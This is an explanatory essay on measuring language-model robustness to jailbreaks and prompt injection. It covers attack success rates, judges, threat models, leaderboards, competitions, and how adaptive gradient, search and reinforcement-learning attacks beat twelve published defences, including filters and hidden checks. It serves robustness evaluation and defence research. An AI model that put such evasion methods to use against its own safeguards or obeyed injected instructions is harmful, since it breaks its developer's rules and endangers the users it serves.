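# Whether one score can summarise how well a language model resists attack

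## Attacks, defences and robustness scores

A language model's robustness is its ability to follow its developer's rules when someone writes inputs meant to make it break them. Companies that buy, sell or deploy models want to know how robust a given model is, and testers usually answer with one number, such as the percentage of attacks that succeeded, a price in dollars or a leaderboard rank. That number summarises a collection of tests, each pairing a particular attack with a particular model. Whether the summary is fair depends on how the testers ran the tests and how the reader intends to use the result.

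### Jailbreaks, prompt injections and defences

Most attacks are either jailbreaks or prompt injections. A jailbreak is any technique that gets past a model's safeguards so that it complies with a request it would otherwise refuse. In a prompt injection, the attacker usually hides instructions in something the model reads while working for someone else, such as a web page, an e-mail or a document, and the model follows them. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, gives the example of a job applicant who hides instructions in a CV for the recruiter's software to approve it for interview.

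Prompt injection is possible because a language model takes in its instructions and data as a single stream of text. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, describes current countermeasures as attempts to add a boundary between instructions and data to a technology that has none. The agency suggests thinking of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a program that an outsider can manipulate into using its own powers for the outsider's benefit.

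In measurement, an attack is a procedure for producing inputs that make a model do what its rules forbid, and a single message is one product of that procedure. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes a jailbreaking method as a process that builds a set of transformations, each of which alters a forbidden request, for instance by adding a suffix or changing the encoding. Testers can run the same procedure against any number of models.

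The defence is the whole protected system: the model, the training that taught it to refuse, and any filters or monitors the developer has added. Testers differ in which of these parts they include. Cisco, a networking company that also sells AI security products, tests the models on its leaderboard without added guardrails, though Sambamoorthy, Chang and Conley, who announced the leaderboard, concede that some cloud providers run filters that nobody can switch off.

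Separating what a defence does from what the model does matters most when somebody claims credit for a good result. In *ACEA*, Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) built an arena where any attacking program can be tested against any defending program on a shared model, and they recorded what ended each round. In one run of thirty rounds, they used a deliberately minimal defence. The defence rate was 1.000, but the model had refused all thirty attacks without help from the defence, so the rate attributable to the defence itself was 0.000.

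### From a test case to a success rate

A test case starts with something the attacker wants, say a guide to building a phishing website. The attack turns that request into an input, the defence returns a response, and a judge decides whether the response gives the attacker what they were after. The judge may be a person, a fixed rule or another language model. The attack success rate, or ASR, is the share of test cases that the judge counts as successes:

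$$\mathrm{ASR}(a,d)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}J(R_i;P_i)$$

Here $P_i$ is the $i$-th forbidden request, $R_i$ is the model's response when attack $a$ is used against defence $d$, and $J$ equals 1 if the judge decides the attack succeeded and 0 if not. If the attack succeeds in 23 of 100 test cases, the ASR is 23%.

Chouldechova and colleagues point out that the attack success rate measures the share of goals met, not the share of attempts that succeed. The attacker may have made hundreds of attempts at each goal, so the rate needs to be reported with the attacker's budget, meaning the tries, queries, computation or money allowed for each test case. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026) had three models attack and defend against each other, and success rates against the three defenders rose from 0–1% after one round to 7.9–16.8% after fifteen.

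A robustness score also depends heavily on the judge that decides whether each attack succeeded. IBM's *Adversarial robustness evaluation metric*, a score between 0 and 1 in its watsonx.governance software, counts a response to an attack against the model if it matches none of a list of refusal phrases. IBM warns that this underrates a model that deflects an attack with a clarifying question or a change of subject. According to *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026), commonly used evaluators differ in how they define a successful jailbreak, and researchers use their verdicts in attack papers, defence papers and rankings. Beijing-AISI's *Jailbreak Attack Results Leaderboard* charts results separately under four judges, one rule-based and three built on language models.

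A robustness test needs a threat model, which is a statement of the attacker's goals, knowledge, access and resources. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST, classifies attacks by much the same criteria. Someone testing a public chatbot might assume the attacker is a stranger with a free account and an afternoon to spend, while someone testing a model that anyone can download has to assume the attacker can inspect its internals.

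Chouldechova and colleagues formally define a threat model as the criteria for success, a probability distribution over the forbidden requests an attacker might bring, and the conditions under which the attacker works. They treat an ASR as an estimate of the probability that the attack succeeds under that threat model, which nobody observes directly. Comparing two ASRs makes sense only if the underlying probabilities are comparable. They imagine one attack with an ASR of 65% and another with 40%. If the testers counted success differently for the two attacks, calling the first one superior would be like comparing two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one.

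### The attack–defence table

One ASR describes one attack against one defence. Testers with several of each can arrange the results in an attack–defence table, with a row for every attack, a column for every defence and a success rate in every cell. The figures in this small example are invented:

| | Defence X | Defence Y |
|---|---|---|
| Role-play attack | 10% | 40% |
| Encoding attack | 50% | 30% |

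A lower attack success rate means a safer system. X is safer against the role-play attack, and Y is safer against the encoding attack. X has the lower average success rate (30%, compared with 35% for Y), but Y has the lower maximum (40%, compared with 50% for X). Anyone who publishes one number per defence has to choose one of these measures, or another, before readers see the results.

Jain and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as both attackers and defenders, producing a three-by-three table of results. Each cell pools 105 contests, five in each of 21 scenarios. Across all attackers, the success rates were 7.9% against Opus, 9.5% against GPT-5.4 and 16.8% against Gemini. The gap between Opus and GPT-5.4 was too small to distinguish from chance.

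Opus and Gemini have opposite weaknesses that those totals don't show. In a follow-up with Opus always attacking and sixty contests per defender, Opus gave away a secret password in 38 contests and Gemini in 12. In another scenario, where the attacker forged a reviewer's authority, Opus never gave in and Gemini gave in 47 times. The attacker was the same in both scenarios, so the difference comes from the task. The researchers chose these scenarios because the first round had shown large gaps in them, so the follow-up shows that such reversals exist and persist on retesting, but not how common they are.

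### Kinds of single score

Publishers compress tables like these in several ways:

- Average ASR: the mean success rate of all tested attacks against a defence.
- Worst-case score: the highest success rate that any one tested attack reaches against it.
- Cost to break: what an attacker would have to spend to find an attack that works reliably.
- Elo-type rating: a strength figure, familiar from chess, fitted to the results of head-to-head contests.
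- Weighted composite: several measurements added together with weights that the publisher has chosen.

Some authors subtract the average attack success rate (ASR) from 1 and call the result the model's robustness. Maloyan (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, justifies this for tasks with a fixed set of possible outputs, and only relative to a fixed family of attacks. Adding an attack to the family may change the robustness score even if the model stays the same. The composite score on Cisco's leaderboard gives half the weight to resistance against single messages and half to resistance over a longer conversation.

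The Elo-type rating needs a formula. As *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026) sets out, each contestant $i$ has a hidden strength $\theta_i$, and the probability that $i$ beats $j$ is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_i-\theta_j)}}$$

A computer finds the strengths that best fit the recorded wins and losses, then rescales them around 1500. Only the differences between ratings are meaningful, and a lead of 400 points corresponds to ten-to-one odds of winning. *Cannot See the Forest for the Trees* (2025) applies such ratings to jailbreak methods, starting every method at 1500.

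*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the Berkeley research nonprofit FAR.AI, ranks four models by a single figure, the amount an attacker would spend to find a "universal" jailbreak. A jailbreak counts as universal if it succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain such as chemical weapons or cyberattack. To estimate the amount, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, collected 67 building blocks of known jailbreaks and tried 1,000 random combinations on each model. They found 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, or about $58 and $278 per jailbreak respectively. They found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so the figure for those two is a statistical lower bound of more than $14,000.

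The price applies to only one way of attacking. Timm and colleagues left out every method that adapts to the model's responses. When they let experts choose the combinations, 500 attempts yielded 385 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5.

F5, which sells security products, publishes a composite score called CASI, where higher means safer. F5's *Introducing the CASI Leaderboard* (2025) objects to plain ASR because it counts all attacks alike, however difficult they are. F5 therefore separates simple attacks from complex ones and considers the least computing power an attack needs to succeed. In a recent edition of F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*, Claude Sonnet 5 led with 98.00, while the models in third to eighth place scored between 93.31 and 92.00. A buyer who looked only at the ranks might think the third model resisted attack much better than the eighth.

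### What "summarise" can mean

People who ask whether a score summarises a table may be asking for any of three things.

They may want to use the score, perhaps together with a figure for each attack's strength, to predict roughly the result in each cell. The average fails at this in the example above, since 30% is twenty points away from both actual results for X. An Elo-type rating is designed for prediction. Its formula converts the gap between an attack's rating and a defence's rating into a success rate. But no choice of ratings can fit the results in the example. If X has the higher rating, the formula predicts that every attack will succeed less often against X than against Y, even though the encoding attack succeeds more often against X.

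Or they may want order: whichever defence has the better score should do at least as well under every attack. A score can preserve order and still be poor at prediction. Suppose the success rates were 5% and 60% against X, and 10% and 90% against Y. The averages, 32.5% and 50%, put X ahead, and X is indeed ahead in both rows, yet nobody could guess from 32.5% that one of the attacks succeeds more often than not. In the original example the order of the defences changes from one row to the next, so no score of any kind can preserve it. (In larger collections of head-to-head results there may even be a cycle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A.)

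The weakest requirement for a score is that, for one stated decision, it lead to the same choice that someone with the whole table would make. It is the weakest because the score's designer can ignore everything in the table that doesn't affect that decision.

A buyer choosing between X and Y, the reader Cisco and F5 have in mind, can often get by with one number, but which number depends on the attackers the buyer expects. If they are casual attackers, half of them using role-play and half using encoding, the average is the right score and X is the better purchase. Y is better if the attackers are likely to share what they learn and settle on whatever works, because the worst-case score is then the right one.

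A developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know how often attacks succeed, as well as how the model ranks against others, since X might be safer than Y under every attack and still be unfit to release. The worst-case score is enough to apply a rule such as "release only if no tested attack succeeds more than 45% of the time", which Y passes and X fails. Other sensible rules require more than one score. Cisco's *Proprietary Problems* (2026) advises organisations to publish ASR by attack family with every model release and to hold back a deployment if results worsen on the top three attack procedures and content types. A developer who follows that advice has to check several separate results, so the combined score on Cisco's own leaderboard would not be enough.

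Researchers comparing defences tend to want the strongest claim, that X is simply a better defence than Y. This means that X does better whatever the attack, and a single row in the two-by-two example is enough to refute it. The researchers could still say that X does better against role-play, or better on average over these two attacks.

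## Testing attacks and defences against each other

Which defence looks better depends on which attacks and defences the testers choose to include. In a sound test, they fix the threat model, choose attacks from different families, choose the defences, run every attack against every defence, add attacks adapted to each defence, and run the attacks on the undefended model as a baseline.

### Fixing the threat model

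Testers begin by deciding what the attacker can see and what resources the attacker has. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, distinguish three levels of access. An attacker with full access can read the model's parameters and calculate how a change to the input would change the output. An attacker with partial access can send any input and see the scores the model gives to its possible outputs. An attacker with the least access sees only the finished reply.

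They gave their own attackers plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether anyone could break a defence, not how much computing it would take. In their view, a defence that a cluster of GPUs can break in 24 hours isn't secure in the way good encryption is. A buyer who worries mainly about casual misuse could reasonably assume an attacker with less computing power.

A threat model is flawed if it leaves out something that ordinary attackers do all the time. In 2024 developers mostly tested their defences with automated attacks limited to a single message. Li, Han and colleagues (2024) instead let human testers hold whole conversations in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, a study from the data company Scale AI. On HarmBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, the humans succeeded more than 70% of the time against defences that the automated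 attacks beat less than 10% of the time. Their released dataset contains 537 jailbreaks and 2,912 prompts, an average of about 5.4 prompts per jailbreak.

That comparison replaces programs with people and single messages with conversations, so it can't show how much each change contributed. But it shows that the single-digit rates depended a good deal on the threat model. Some testers, including Cisco, now score whole conversations as well as single messages.

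### Choosing the attacks

Nasr and colleagues used four kinds of attack. Gradient-based attacks calculate which changes to the input would push the model towards a forbidden reply. Reinforcement-learning attacks train a second language model to write attacks, rewarding it for the ones that work. Search attacks keep the most promising inputs from a pool and vary them over many generations. In the fourth kind, human testers write the attacks, using trial and error and their understanding of the situation.

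The families of attack have different weaknesses, which is the main reason to use several. Human testers are expensive and vary in skill. Gradient-based attacks usually need full access to the model, and they work less reliably on text than on images. GCG, the best-known gradient-based attack, makes 512 queries at each of 500 steps, or 256,000 in all, to tune a suffix of twenty tokens (words or fragments of words). A developer who tests only with GCG and a small query budget may report a low success rate because the attack ran out of queries.

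Many developers don't look for new attacks, and instead reuse a published list of prompts that worked on earlier models. The score then depends on the list as much as on the defence. Suppose, with invented figures, that a list contains ten attacks and the developer trained the defence on eight of them. Those eight never succeed and the other two succeed 80% of the time, so the average attack success rate is 16%. Without any change to the defence, the average would fall to zero if the testers dropped the two unfamiliar attacks, or rise to 44% if they added eight more like them to the original list.

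Developers often use known attacks as examples while they build a defence. Nasr and colleagues found that defences with near-zero attack success rates on public benchmarks were often among the easiest to break with new attacks.

Fixed lists of attacks are still useful. They take little effort to run, they test every defence on the same inputs, and a developer can rerun them after each update to check that an old weakness hasn't come back. They also approximate an attacker who copies a prompt from a forum. For those purposes, a fixed attack is worth including in the table, as long as the testers label it as fixed and include other kinds of attack.

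### Choosing the defences

The twelve defences that Nasr and colleagues tested work in four ways. Some add to the prompt. Prompt Sandwiching, for example, repeats the user's request after any untrusted text so that the model doesn't lose track of it. Others train the model on examples of attacks. A third group, filters, uses separate models to classify inputs or outputs as safe or unsafe. The rest depend on something the attacker supposedly doesn't know. Data Sentinel, for instance, asks a model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the incoming text, and flags the text as hostile if the model fails.

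Using a variety of defences gives the attacks a fair test, since an attack that gets past a filter may have no effect on a model with better training. But to compare the defences, testers need to apply them all to the same underlying model and use the same test cases.

In the arena that Shen and colleagues built, results depended heavily on the underlying model. Their simplest filter let through no successful attacks in 30 rounds when it protected one model, and 21 in 30 when it protected another. Two vendors who tested that filter on different models could therefore report attack success rates of 0% and 70%. Nasr and colleagues tested each defence largely on the benchmark its developers had used, so they warn readers not to compare their figures across defences.

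It also helps to include a defence that the testers expect to fail. On the more vulnerable model, the attacker succeeded in 19 of 30 rounds against one version of the simple filter and 21 of 30 against the other, but in none against either version of a more elaborate one. Without the simple filter's results, a reader couldn't have told whether the zeros came from a good defence, a weak attacker or a judge that never recorded a success.

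### Running every pairing

Testers should then run every attack against every defence. The 2025 Amazon Nova AI Challenge shows what they can miss if they skip some pairings. Five university teams built attacking programs, five others built coding assistants to withstand them, and Sahai, Goyal and colleagues (2025) published the result of every pairing in *Amazon Nova AI Challenge*.

In the opening tournament, the first-placed attacker succeeded in 26.5% of its conversations with the top-ranked defender and 59.0% of those with the bottom-ranked one. The third-placed attacker succeeded in 1.5% and 79.0%, respectively. Testing the two attackers only on the bottom-ranked defender would have put the third-placed one ahead by 20 percentage points.

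Blank cells cause a similar problem. If the testers skip the strongest attack against one defence, perhaps because it is slow to run, that defence's average covers an easier set of attacks than the other defences' averages. Testers who can't fill the whole table can compare the defences using only the attacks they ran against all of them.

The work needed to fill in the full table depends on the kind of attack. With a fixed attack, testers can generate the inputs once and give them to every defence. They have to run an attack separately against each defence if it holds a conversation or learns from its failures, because what it sends next depends on the earlier replies.

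Nasr and colleagues tested each defence with the attack they thought most likely to beat it, rather than testing every attack against every defence. This served their purpose of showing that each defence could be beaten, but their results can't establish which attack is best overall.

### Adapting attacks to each defence

The strongest objection to a table of fixed attacks is that real attackers adapt to the defence they face. Computer security researchers have long assumed that an attacker knows how a defence works and plans around it. Nasr and colleagues argue that language model researchers stopped making this assumption, and they return to it in their own work. Each of their attacks repeatedly proposes inputs, scores them against the defence, and uses the best ones to update its next proposals.

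The defences' developers had mostly reported success rates near zero. The adaptive attacks exceeded 90% against most of the twelve:

| Defence | Approach | Adaptive attack | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Added prompt | Search | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Added prompt | Search | Above 95% |
| RPO | Added prompt | Reinforcement learning | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Training | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
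| StruQ | Training | Reinforcement learning | Succeeded in every case |
| MetaSecAlign | Training | Search | 96% |
| Protect AI Detector | Filter | Search | Above 90% |
| PromptGuard | Filter | Search | Above 90% |
| Model Armor | Filter | Search | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Filter | Search | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Hidden check | Reinforcement learning | Succeeded in every case |
| MELON | Hidden check | Search | 95% |

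Fixed attacks on the same benchmark allow a direct comparison for some of these defences. On AgentDojo, which tests models that carry out tasks with tools such as e-mail and files, fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching. MetaSecAlign's developers had reported an attack success rate of 2% there.

The result for MELON shows how much an attacker gains from knowing the defence. MELON runs the model twice, once normally and once with a harmless request in place of the user's, and raises an alarm if the model takes the same action both times. The search attack succeeded 76% of the time without any information about this check, and 95% of the time when the researchers gave it full knowledge of how MELON works. The attack therefore usually succeeded even without the details that MELON's developers might reasonably say outsiders won't have.

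Some of the other attackers had help that an outsider might lack. Against the filters, the search attack received the filter's confidence score after each try, which indicated how close it was to getting through. The figures above 90% therefore apply to an attacker with that feedback. The more than 500 people who took part in an online contest often had limited information about the system they were attacking, but they succeeded in every scenario the researchers evaluated. They produced 265 successful attacks against Spotlighting and 69 against MELON.

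On a selected subset of scenarios and defences, the search attack succeeded 69% of the time and the humans 100%. A scenario counted as a human success if any participant managed it, so the result doesn't show that a typical human tester beats the search attack.

An adaptive attack takes up one row of the table, even though it sends different inputs to each defence, because the testers run the same procedure in every column. For example, they might run the search program afresh against each defence, with the same feedback and a fixed number of queries. If they spend a week on one defence and an afternoon on another, the difference between the two cells partly reflects their effort.

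If an adaptive attack has a high success rate, the defence has failed. A low success rate may mean that the defence is good or that the testers have not found the right attack yet. The second explanation was correct for the scenarios where the search attack failed and people succeeded. Nasr and colleagues conclude that testing can never prove a defence robust, and that the most a developer can report is that a serious attempt to break it failed. They suggest that developers make this attempt themselves, because whoever designs a defence is often best placed to find its weak points.

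### Running the undefended model

When an attack fails, the success rate alone doesn't show why. The model may have refused by itself, as in the thirty-round run described earlier, where a filter that did nothing got a perfect score. If a filter does block an attack, the test can't show how dangerous the attack was, because the model never answers.

Shen and colleagues deal with blocked attacks by letting the model answer anyway. The judge scores the answer, but nobody receives it. They also record which of four things ended each round: the defence blocked the input, the defence altered the reply, the model refused unaided, or the attack succeeded. From these records they calculate two rates over $N$ rounds:

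$$\text{defence rate}=\frac{\text{rounds in which the attacker obtained nothing}}{N}$$

$$\text{attributed defence rate}=\frac{\text{rounds the defence blocked or altered}}{N}$$

In the run with the idle filter, the two rates were 1.000 and 0.000, and a run with a different model gave the same result. Both rates were 1.000 against another team's defence, which blocked all six attacks it faced.

The attributed rate can still flatter a defence. It includes every attack that the defence blocked, even those that the model would have refused anyway. Suppose a model on its own refuses 28 of thirty attacks, and a filter in front of it blocks all thirty. The filter's attributed rate is 1.000, yet it prevented only two successes. A baseline run on the undefended model makes this visible, because the testers can subtract one success rate from the other:

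$$\mathrm{ASR}(a,\text{model alone})-\mathrm{ASR}(a,\text{model with defence})$$

The difference here is 2/30, or about 7 percentage points. Shen and colleagues capture some of this with a separate score for how much less harmful the delivered answer is than the model's original one.

Their method of scoring blocked attacks doesn't fully replace a baseline run. An attacker who has to get past a filter may write a tamer message than one who faces the model alone, so the model's answer understates the danger of running it without a filter. If the attack adapts, the testers should let it adapt to the undefended model as well. When a defence rewrites the attacker's message, the arena also has no record of how the model would have answered the original, because the model answers only the rewritten version.

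The baseline also shows whether a test can distinguish between defences. On one model in the arena, attack success rates were between 0.000 and 0.033 for all four defences, which would be little help to anyone choosing among them. On the most vulnerable model, the rates were 0.000, 0.000, 0.633 and 0.700. If most attacks fail on the undefended model, testers need stronger attacks or a weaker model before they can say much about the defences. Even if they use a weaker model to compare defences, a buyer still needs the attack success rate for the model they plan to deploy.

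### How competitions scored both sides

Competitions have to turn a full table of results into rankings for both attackers and defenders, under rules that every team will try to exploit. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) describes an early example, which Google Brain organised for the 2017 NIPS machine-learning conference. Attacking programs altered photographs very slightly to make image classifiers mislabel them, and defending programs tried to label the altered photographs correctly.

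The final round had 156 attacks, 107 defences and 5,000 secret images. The organisers ran every attack, then gave the altered images to every defence. They scored each defence $d$ with

$$\frac{1}{|A|N}\sum_{a\in A}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\left[d(a(I_k))=\text{true label of }I_k\right]$$

where $A$ is the set of attacks, $N$ is the number of images, $I_k$ is the $k$-th image, and the bracket equals 1 when the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. The score is therefore the share of altered images that the defence labelled correctly, averaged over all attacks. Most of the attacks only had to produce a wrong label, and their score was the share of images, averaged over all defences, on which they did so. The others had to produce one particular wrong label.

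The organisers calculated these averages using only opponents that processed every image without crashing or running out of time, so that nobody gained or lost points from a broken program. The published totals imply that 145 attacks and 105 defences did so.

The winning defence scored 95.3%, but the organisers later calculated that its accuracy against the attack that hurt it most was 11.8%. The defence with the best worst-case accuracy, 53.6%, had finished 24th. The attackers also couldn't query the defences while creating their images. Kurakin and colleagues note that the winner's approach, cleaning the image before classifying it, belongs to a family of defences that had failed against attackers who knew about them.

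A defence scored zero for any image it did not label, so it could not gain by refusing to answer. A defence for a language model is usually supposed to refuse, and a program that refused every request would block every attack. The Nova challenge therefore had to penalise defences that made the model less useful.

Each Nova tournament had 25 pairings of 200 conversations, with up to five prompts in each conversation. The attacker won a conversation if the coding assistant produced Python code with a security flaw or helped with a cyberattack. An automatic analyser looked for the flaws, and panels of three human experts judged the rest by majority. The defence success rate, or DSR, was the share of conversations that the attacker failed to win. The organisers then adjusted both sides' results:

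$$\text{attacker's score}=\mathrm{ASR}\times\frac{\text{diversity}}{100}$$

$$\text{defender's score}=\text{average DSR}\times\left(\frac{\text{utility}}{100}\right)^4$$

The organisers included the diversity figure to stop attackers from exploiting one weakness repeatedly. It fell when an attacker's successful conversations were worded similarly. In the third tournament, one attacker succeeded in 19% of its conversations with a defender but scored only 11.4, because its diversity was about 60. The organisers calculated this score for each pairing and averaged each attacker's scores over the five defenders.

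Utility was the defender's performance on legitimate coding tasks and security questions, as a percentage of the original model's. The organisers capped it at 100 so that teams couldn't make up for poor security by improving the model's coding. Some of the legitimate tasks resembled attacks, to check whether defenders refused harmless requests.

Raising utility to the fourth power makes the penalty severe. A defender that loses a tenth of its usefulness loses about a third of its score. The results of the first tournament show how much depends on that exponent. The last column below gives the scores that plain multiplication, with no exponent, would have produced:

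| Final rank | DSR | Utility | Official score | Score without the exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.10 | 100.00 | 90.10 | 90.10 |
| 2 | 75.10 | 91.91 | 53.58 | 69.02 |
| 3 | 50.30 | 100.00 | 50.30 | 50.30 |
| 4 | 87.10 | 74.66 | 27.06 | 65.03 |
| 5 | 41.40 | 82.55 | 19.22 | 34.18 |

The fourth-placed defender resisted 87% of attacks, while the third-placed one resisted only half. The fourth-placed team would have come second on DSR alone and third with plain multiplication. Sahai and colleagues say they tried several formulas and chose one that matched their sense of what a good defender should be. That is a reasonable way to run a contest, but a buyer willing to give up more or less usefulness for security would rank the same five systems differently.

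The penalty changed how the teams behaved, and by the third tournament no defender had a utility below 95. But the organisers struggled to keep writing new utility tests as the attacks evolved, and suggested that attacking teams share the work in future. Amazon's *Call for Proposals* for the 2026 challenge adopted the idea by requiring attacking teams to build simulated benign users as well. Part of their score came from how useful the resulting applications were and how human the simulated users seemed.

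Organisers should also calculate the score of an entrant that does nothing. In an older contest, DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge, automated systems found and patched flaws in software while attacking each other's copies, and each system's score was the product of measures of availability, security and evaluation. *Quantifiable & Comparable Evaluations of Cyber Defensive Capabilities* (2019) reports that one competitor simulated an entry that did nothing and claimed it would have finished third.

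Competition scores also depend on what the other contestants do. From the second Nova tournament onwards, attackers had 200 unscored conversations with each defender beforehand, and their programs could adapt automatically to what they learned. Defenders trained on the attacks from earlier rounds, so a successful attacker gave its opponents plenty to learn from. Sahai and colleagues thought this was why the rankings changed so much from one tournament to the next.

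*RedTWIZ* (2025), a paper by the attacking team from NOVA University in Lisbon, reports that the team's score fell from 27.83% in the first tournament to 12.29% in the third. Over the same period, the team expanded its program from four attack strategies to seven and added a planner to choose among them, so the program was almost certainly getting better while its score fell. The score would be more informative alongside a result against a defence that stayed the same throughout.

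In other contests, the scoring formula makes a team's score depend partly on its rivals. *Prompt Injection Attacks in Defended Systems* (2024) describes one in which teams tried to extract a secret from a protected model. A team earned 1,000 points for succeeding in its first chat and 50 fewer for each further chat it needed, and the first three teams to break a defence received bonuses of 200, 100 and 50. *Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition* (2024) sets out a scheme that also multiplies a team's points by a value for the defence. The organisers update that value whenever another team breaks the defence, so a team's score against it can change after the team has finished attacking.

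## Defining success, budget and error for each measurement

Filling every cell of an attack–defence table is only worthwhile if the cells are comparable. Before testers call one success rate higher than another, they have to settle five things for both: what counts as success, who or what judges it, how many tries the attacker gets, which prompts the attacker starts from, and how the model's replies are sampled. Chouldechova and colleagues require the rates to estimate comparable probabilities, which they no longer do if one attack gets more tries than another. Each rate must also estimate its own probability accurately, and it may not if the judge makes more mistakes on one model's replies than on another's.

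### The number of tries

Suppose that an attack on model X succeeds with probability 5% on each try, whatever the prompt. On model Y it always succeeds for 8% of prompts and never for the rest. (These models are unrelated to defences X and Y in the earlier table.) If one success in the allowed tries is enough, the expected attack success rates are:

| Tries per prompt | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
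| 1 | 5% | 8% |
| 2 | 9.8% | 8% |
| 10 | 40.1% | 8% |
| 100 | 99.4% | 8% |

X looks safer at one try and worse at every larger budget. An attacker with $k$ tries comes away with nothing only if all of them fail. If the tries are independent and each succeeds with probability $p$, they all fail with probability $(1-p)^k$, so at least one succeeds with probability $1-(1-p)^k$. For X at 100 tries, that is $1-0.95^{100}$, or about 99.4%. When prompts differ, each prompt $i$ has its own probability $p_i$, and the ASR at $k$ tries is the average over all $n$ prompts:

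$$\mathrm{ASR}_k=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[1-(1-p_i)^k\right]$$

For Y, $p_i$ is 1 for 8% of the prompts and 0 for the others, so its ASR stays at 8% regardless of the number of tries. Putting the average of 8% into the single-prompt formula would instead give an ASR of 99.98% at 100 tries. Using the average this way never underestimates ASR, but it can greatly overestimate it when prompts differ a lot.

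The formula also assumes that one try on a prompt has no effect on the next, which is often false. A model that always picks its most probable next word will answer the same message identically a hundred times. An adaptive attack learns from its failures, so its later tries are better than its first. A provider may also block an account that sends many similar messages. In these cases, the probability of success within $k$ tries is

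$$1-\prod_{j=1}^{k}(1-h_j)$$

where $h_j$ is the probability that try $j$ succeeds if all the earlier ones have failed. Testers rarely know these probabilities, so they have to run the attack with the full budget and count the successes.

If the tries are independent, testers can use one large set of results to calculate the ASR for any smaller budget. Limbach, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful*, give the formula for a prompt on which $s$ of $m$ recorded tries succeeded:

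$$1-\binom{m-s}{k}\Big/\binom{m}{k}$$

With 5 successes in 100 tries, the estimated chance of at least one success within a budget of 20 tries is 68.1%. Treating the observed 5% as the true probability gives $1-0.95^{20}$, or 64.2%. Limbach and colleagues show that this method's estimates are too low on average.

Researchers publish comparisons between attacks with very different budgets. In one example discussed by Chouldechova and colleagues, Huang and colleagues reported an ASR on Llama 2 13B Chat of 89% for their own attack, Generation Exploitation, and 31% for GCG, the gradient-based attack described earlier. Generation Exploitation's figure was based on the best of 392 replies to each prompt, and GCG's on a single reply. An attack that works 1% of the time would succeed at least once in 392 tries about 98% of the time, so the two figures can't show which attack is better.

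Extra tries alone can account for much of a jailbreak's apparent success. Chouldechova and colleagues sent Llama 2 7B Chat 160 unaltered forbidden requests from Chu and colleagues' study of 17 jailbreak methods, sampling fifty replies to each. At least one reply counted as a success for 83% of the requests. In the original study, with about the same number of tries, the best jailbreak reached 88% on that model and most of the others stayed below 60%. The two teams used different judges, so the gap between 83% and 88% means little. Still, anyone claiming that a jailbreak works should show that it beats the plain request at the same number of tries.

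### Sampling settings and software details

A language model usually picks each word at random from a set of likely ones, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Chouldechova and colleagues tested two Llama 2 chat models on 100 prompts under 49 combinations of temperature and other sampling settings, collecting 49 replies to each prompt under each combination. With one reply per prompt, the attack success rate stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, but with all 49 replies it rose steadily with temperature.

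The rise came from a change in how successes were spread across prompts. At higher temperatures, the chance of success fell for many prompts but rose slightly above zero for others that had been almost perfectly safe. The models became less like Y and more like X, and a test with one try per prompt could hardly detect the change.

Most researchers avoid the randomness by making the model always choose its most probable next word. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, object that chatbots don't normally run this way. A model that appears safe in such a test may still give harmful replies a significant share of the time in ordinary use.

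Small differences in software can also change the ASR. Beyer and colleagues ran GCG against Llama 3.1 8B Instruct several times, changing only details such as the template around the user's message, the numerical precision and the filter that removes unusable inputs. The ASR ranged from 71% to 85%, and fell to 47% when they left out the system message, the standing instructions that come before the user's text. In a test on Llama 2, correctly handling one invisible space at the start of the reply raised the ASR from 63% to 91%. Two careful teams could therefore run the same attack on the same model and prompts and get ASRs that differ by more than the improvement many papers claim.

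### The threshold for success

Many automated judges give each reply a harmfulness score between 0 and 1, and testers count the attack as successful if the score is above a threshold. Limbach and colleagues show the problem with this using an example of four tries per prompt and a threshold of 0.5. If every reply scores 0.49, the ASR is 0. If one reply scores 0.51 and the other three score 0, the ASR is 1. Four replies scoring 0.99 also give an ASR of 1, because the rate ignores severity above the threshold.

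Their alternative averages the result over every possible threshold and every number of tries up to the maximum. It gives 0.49 in the first case and about 0.32 in the second, which reverses their order. The new order is right only if the judge's scores measure harm on an even scale, and a judge trained to separate refusals from compliance may not score that way. Reporting the ASR at two or three thresholds is simpler and shows whether the ranking depends on the threshold.

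### The judge

Birhan, Rostamzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *COPEX*, compared two ways of judging attacks on models that use outside tools. Their fixed rules searched the log of each test for a particular event, such as a call to a malicious tool. Their other judge was a language model that decided whether the attacker had achieved the goal. They scored the same six attacks both ways, and the average ASR was 76.7% with fixed rules and 83.3% with the model judge:

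| Model under attack | Fixed rules | Model judge |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.0% | 73.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 73.3% | 80.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 | 83.3% | 86.7% |
| Grok 4.3 | 80.0% | 93.3% |

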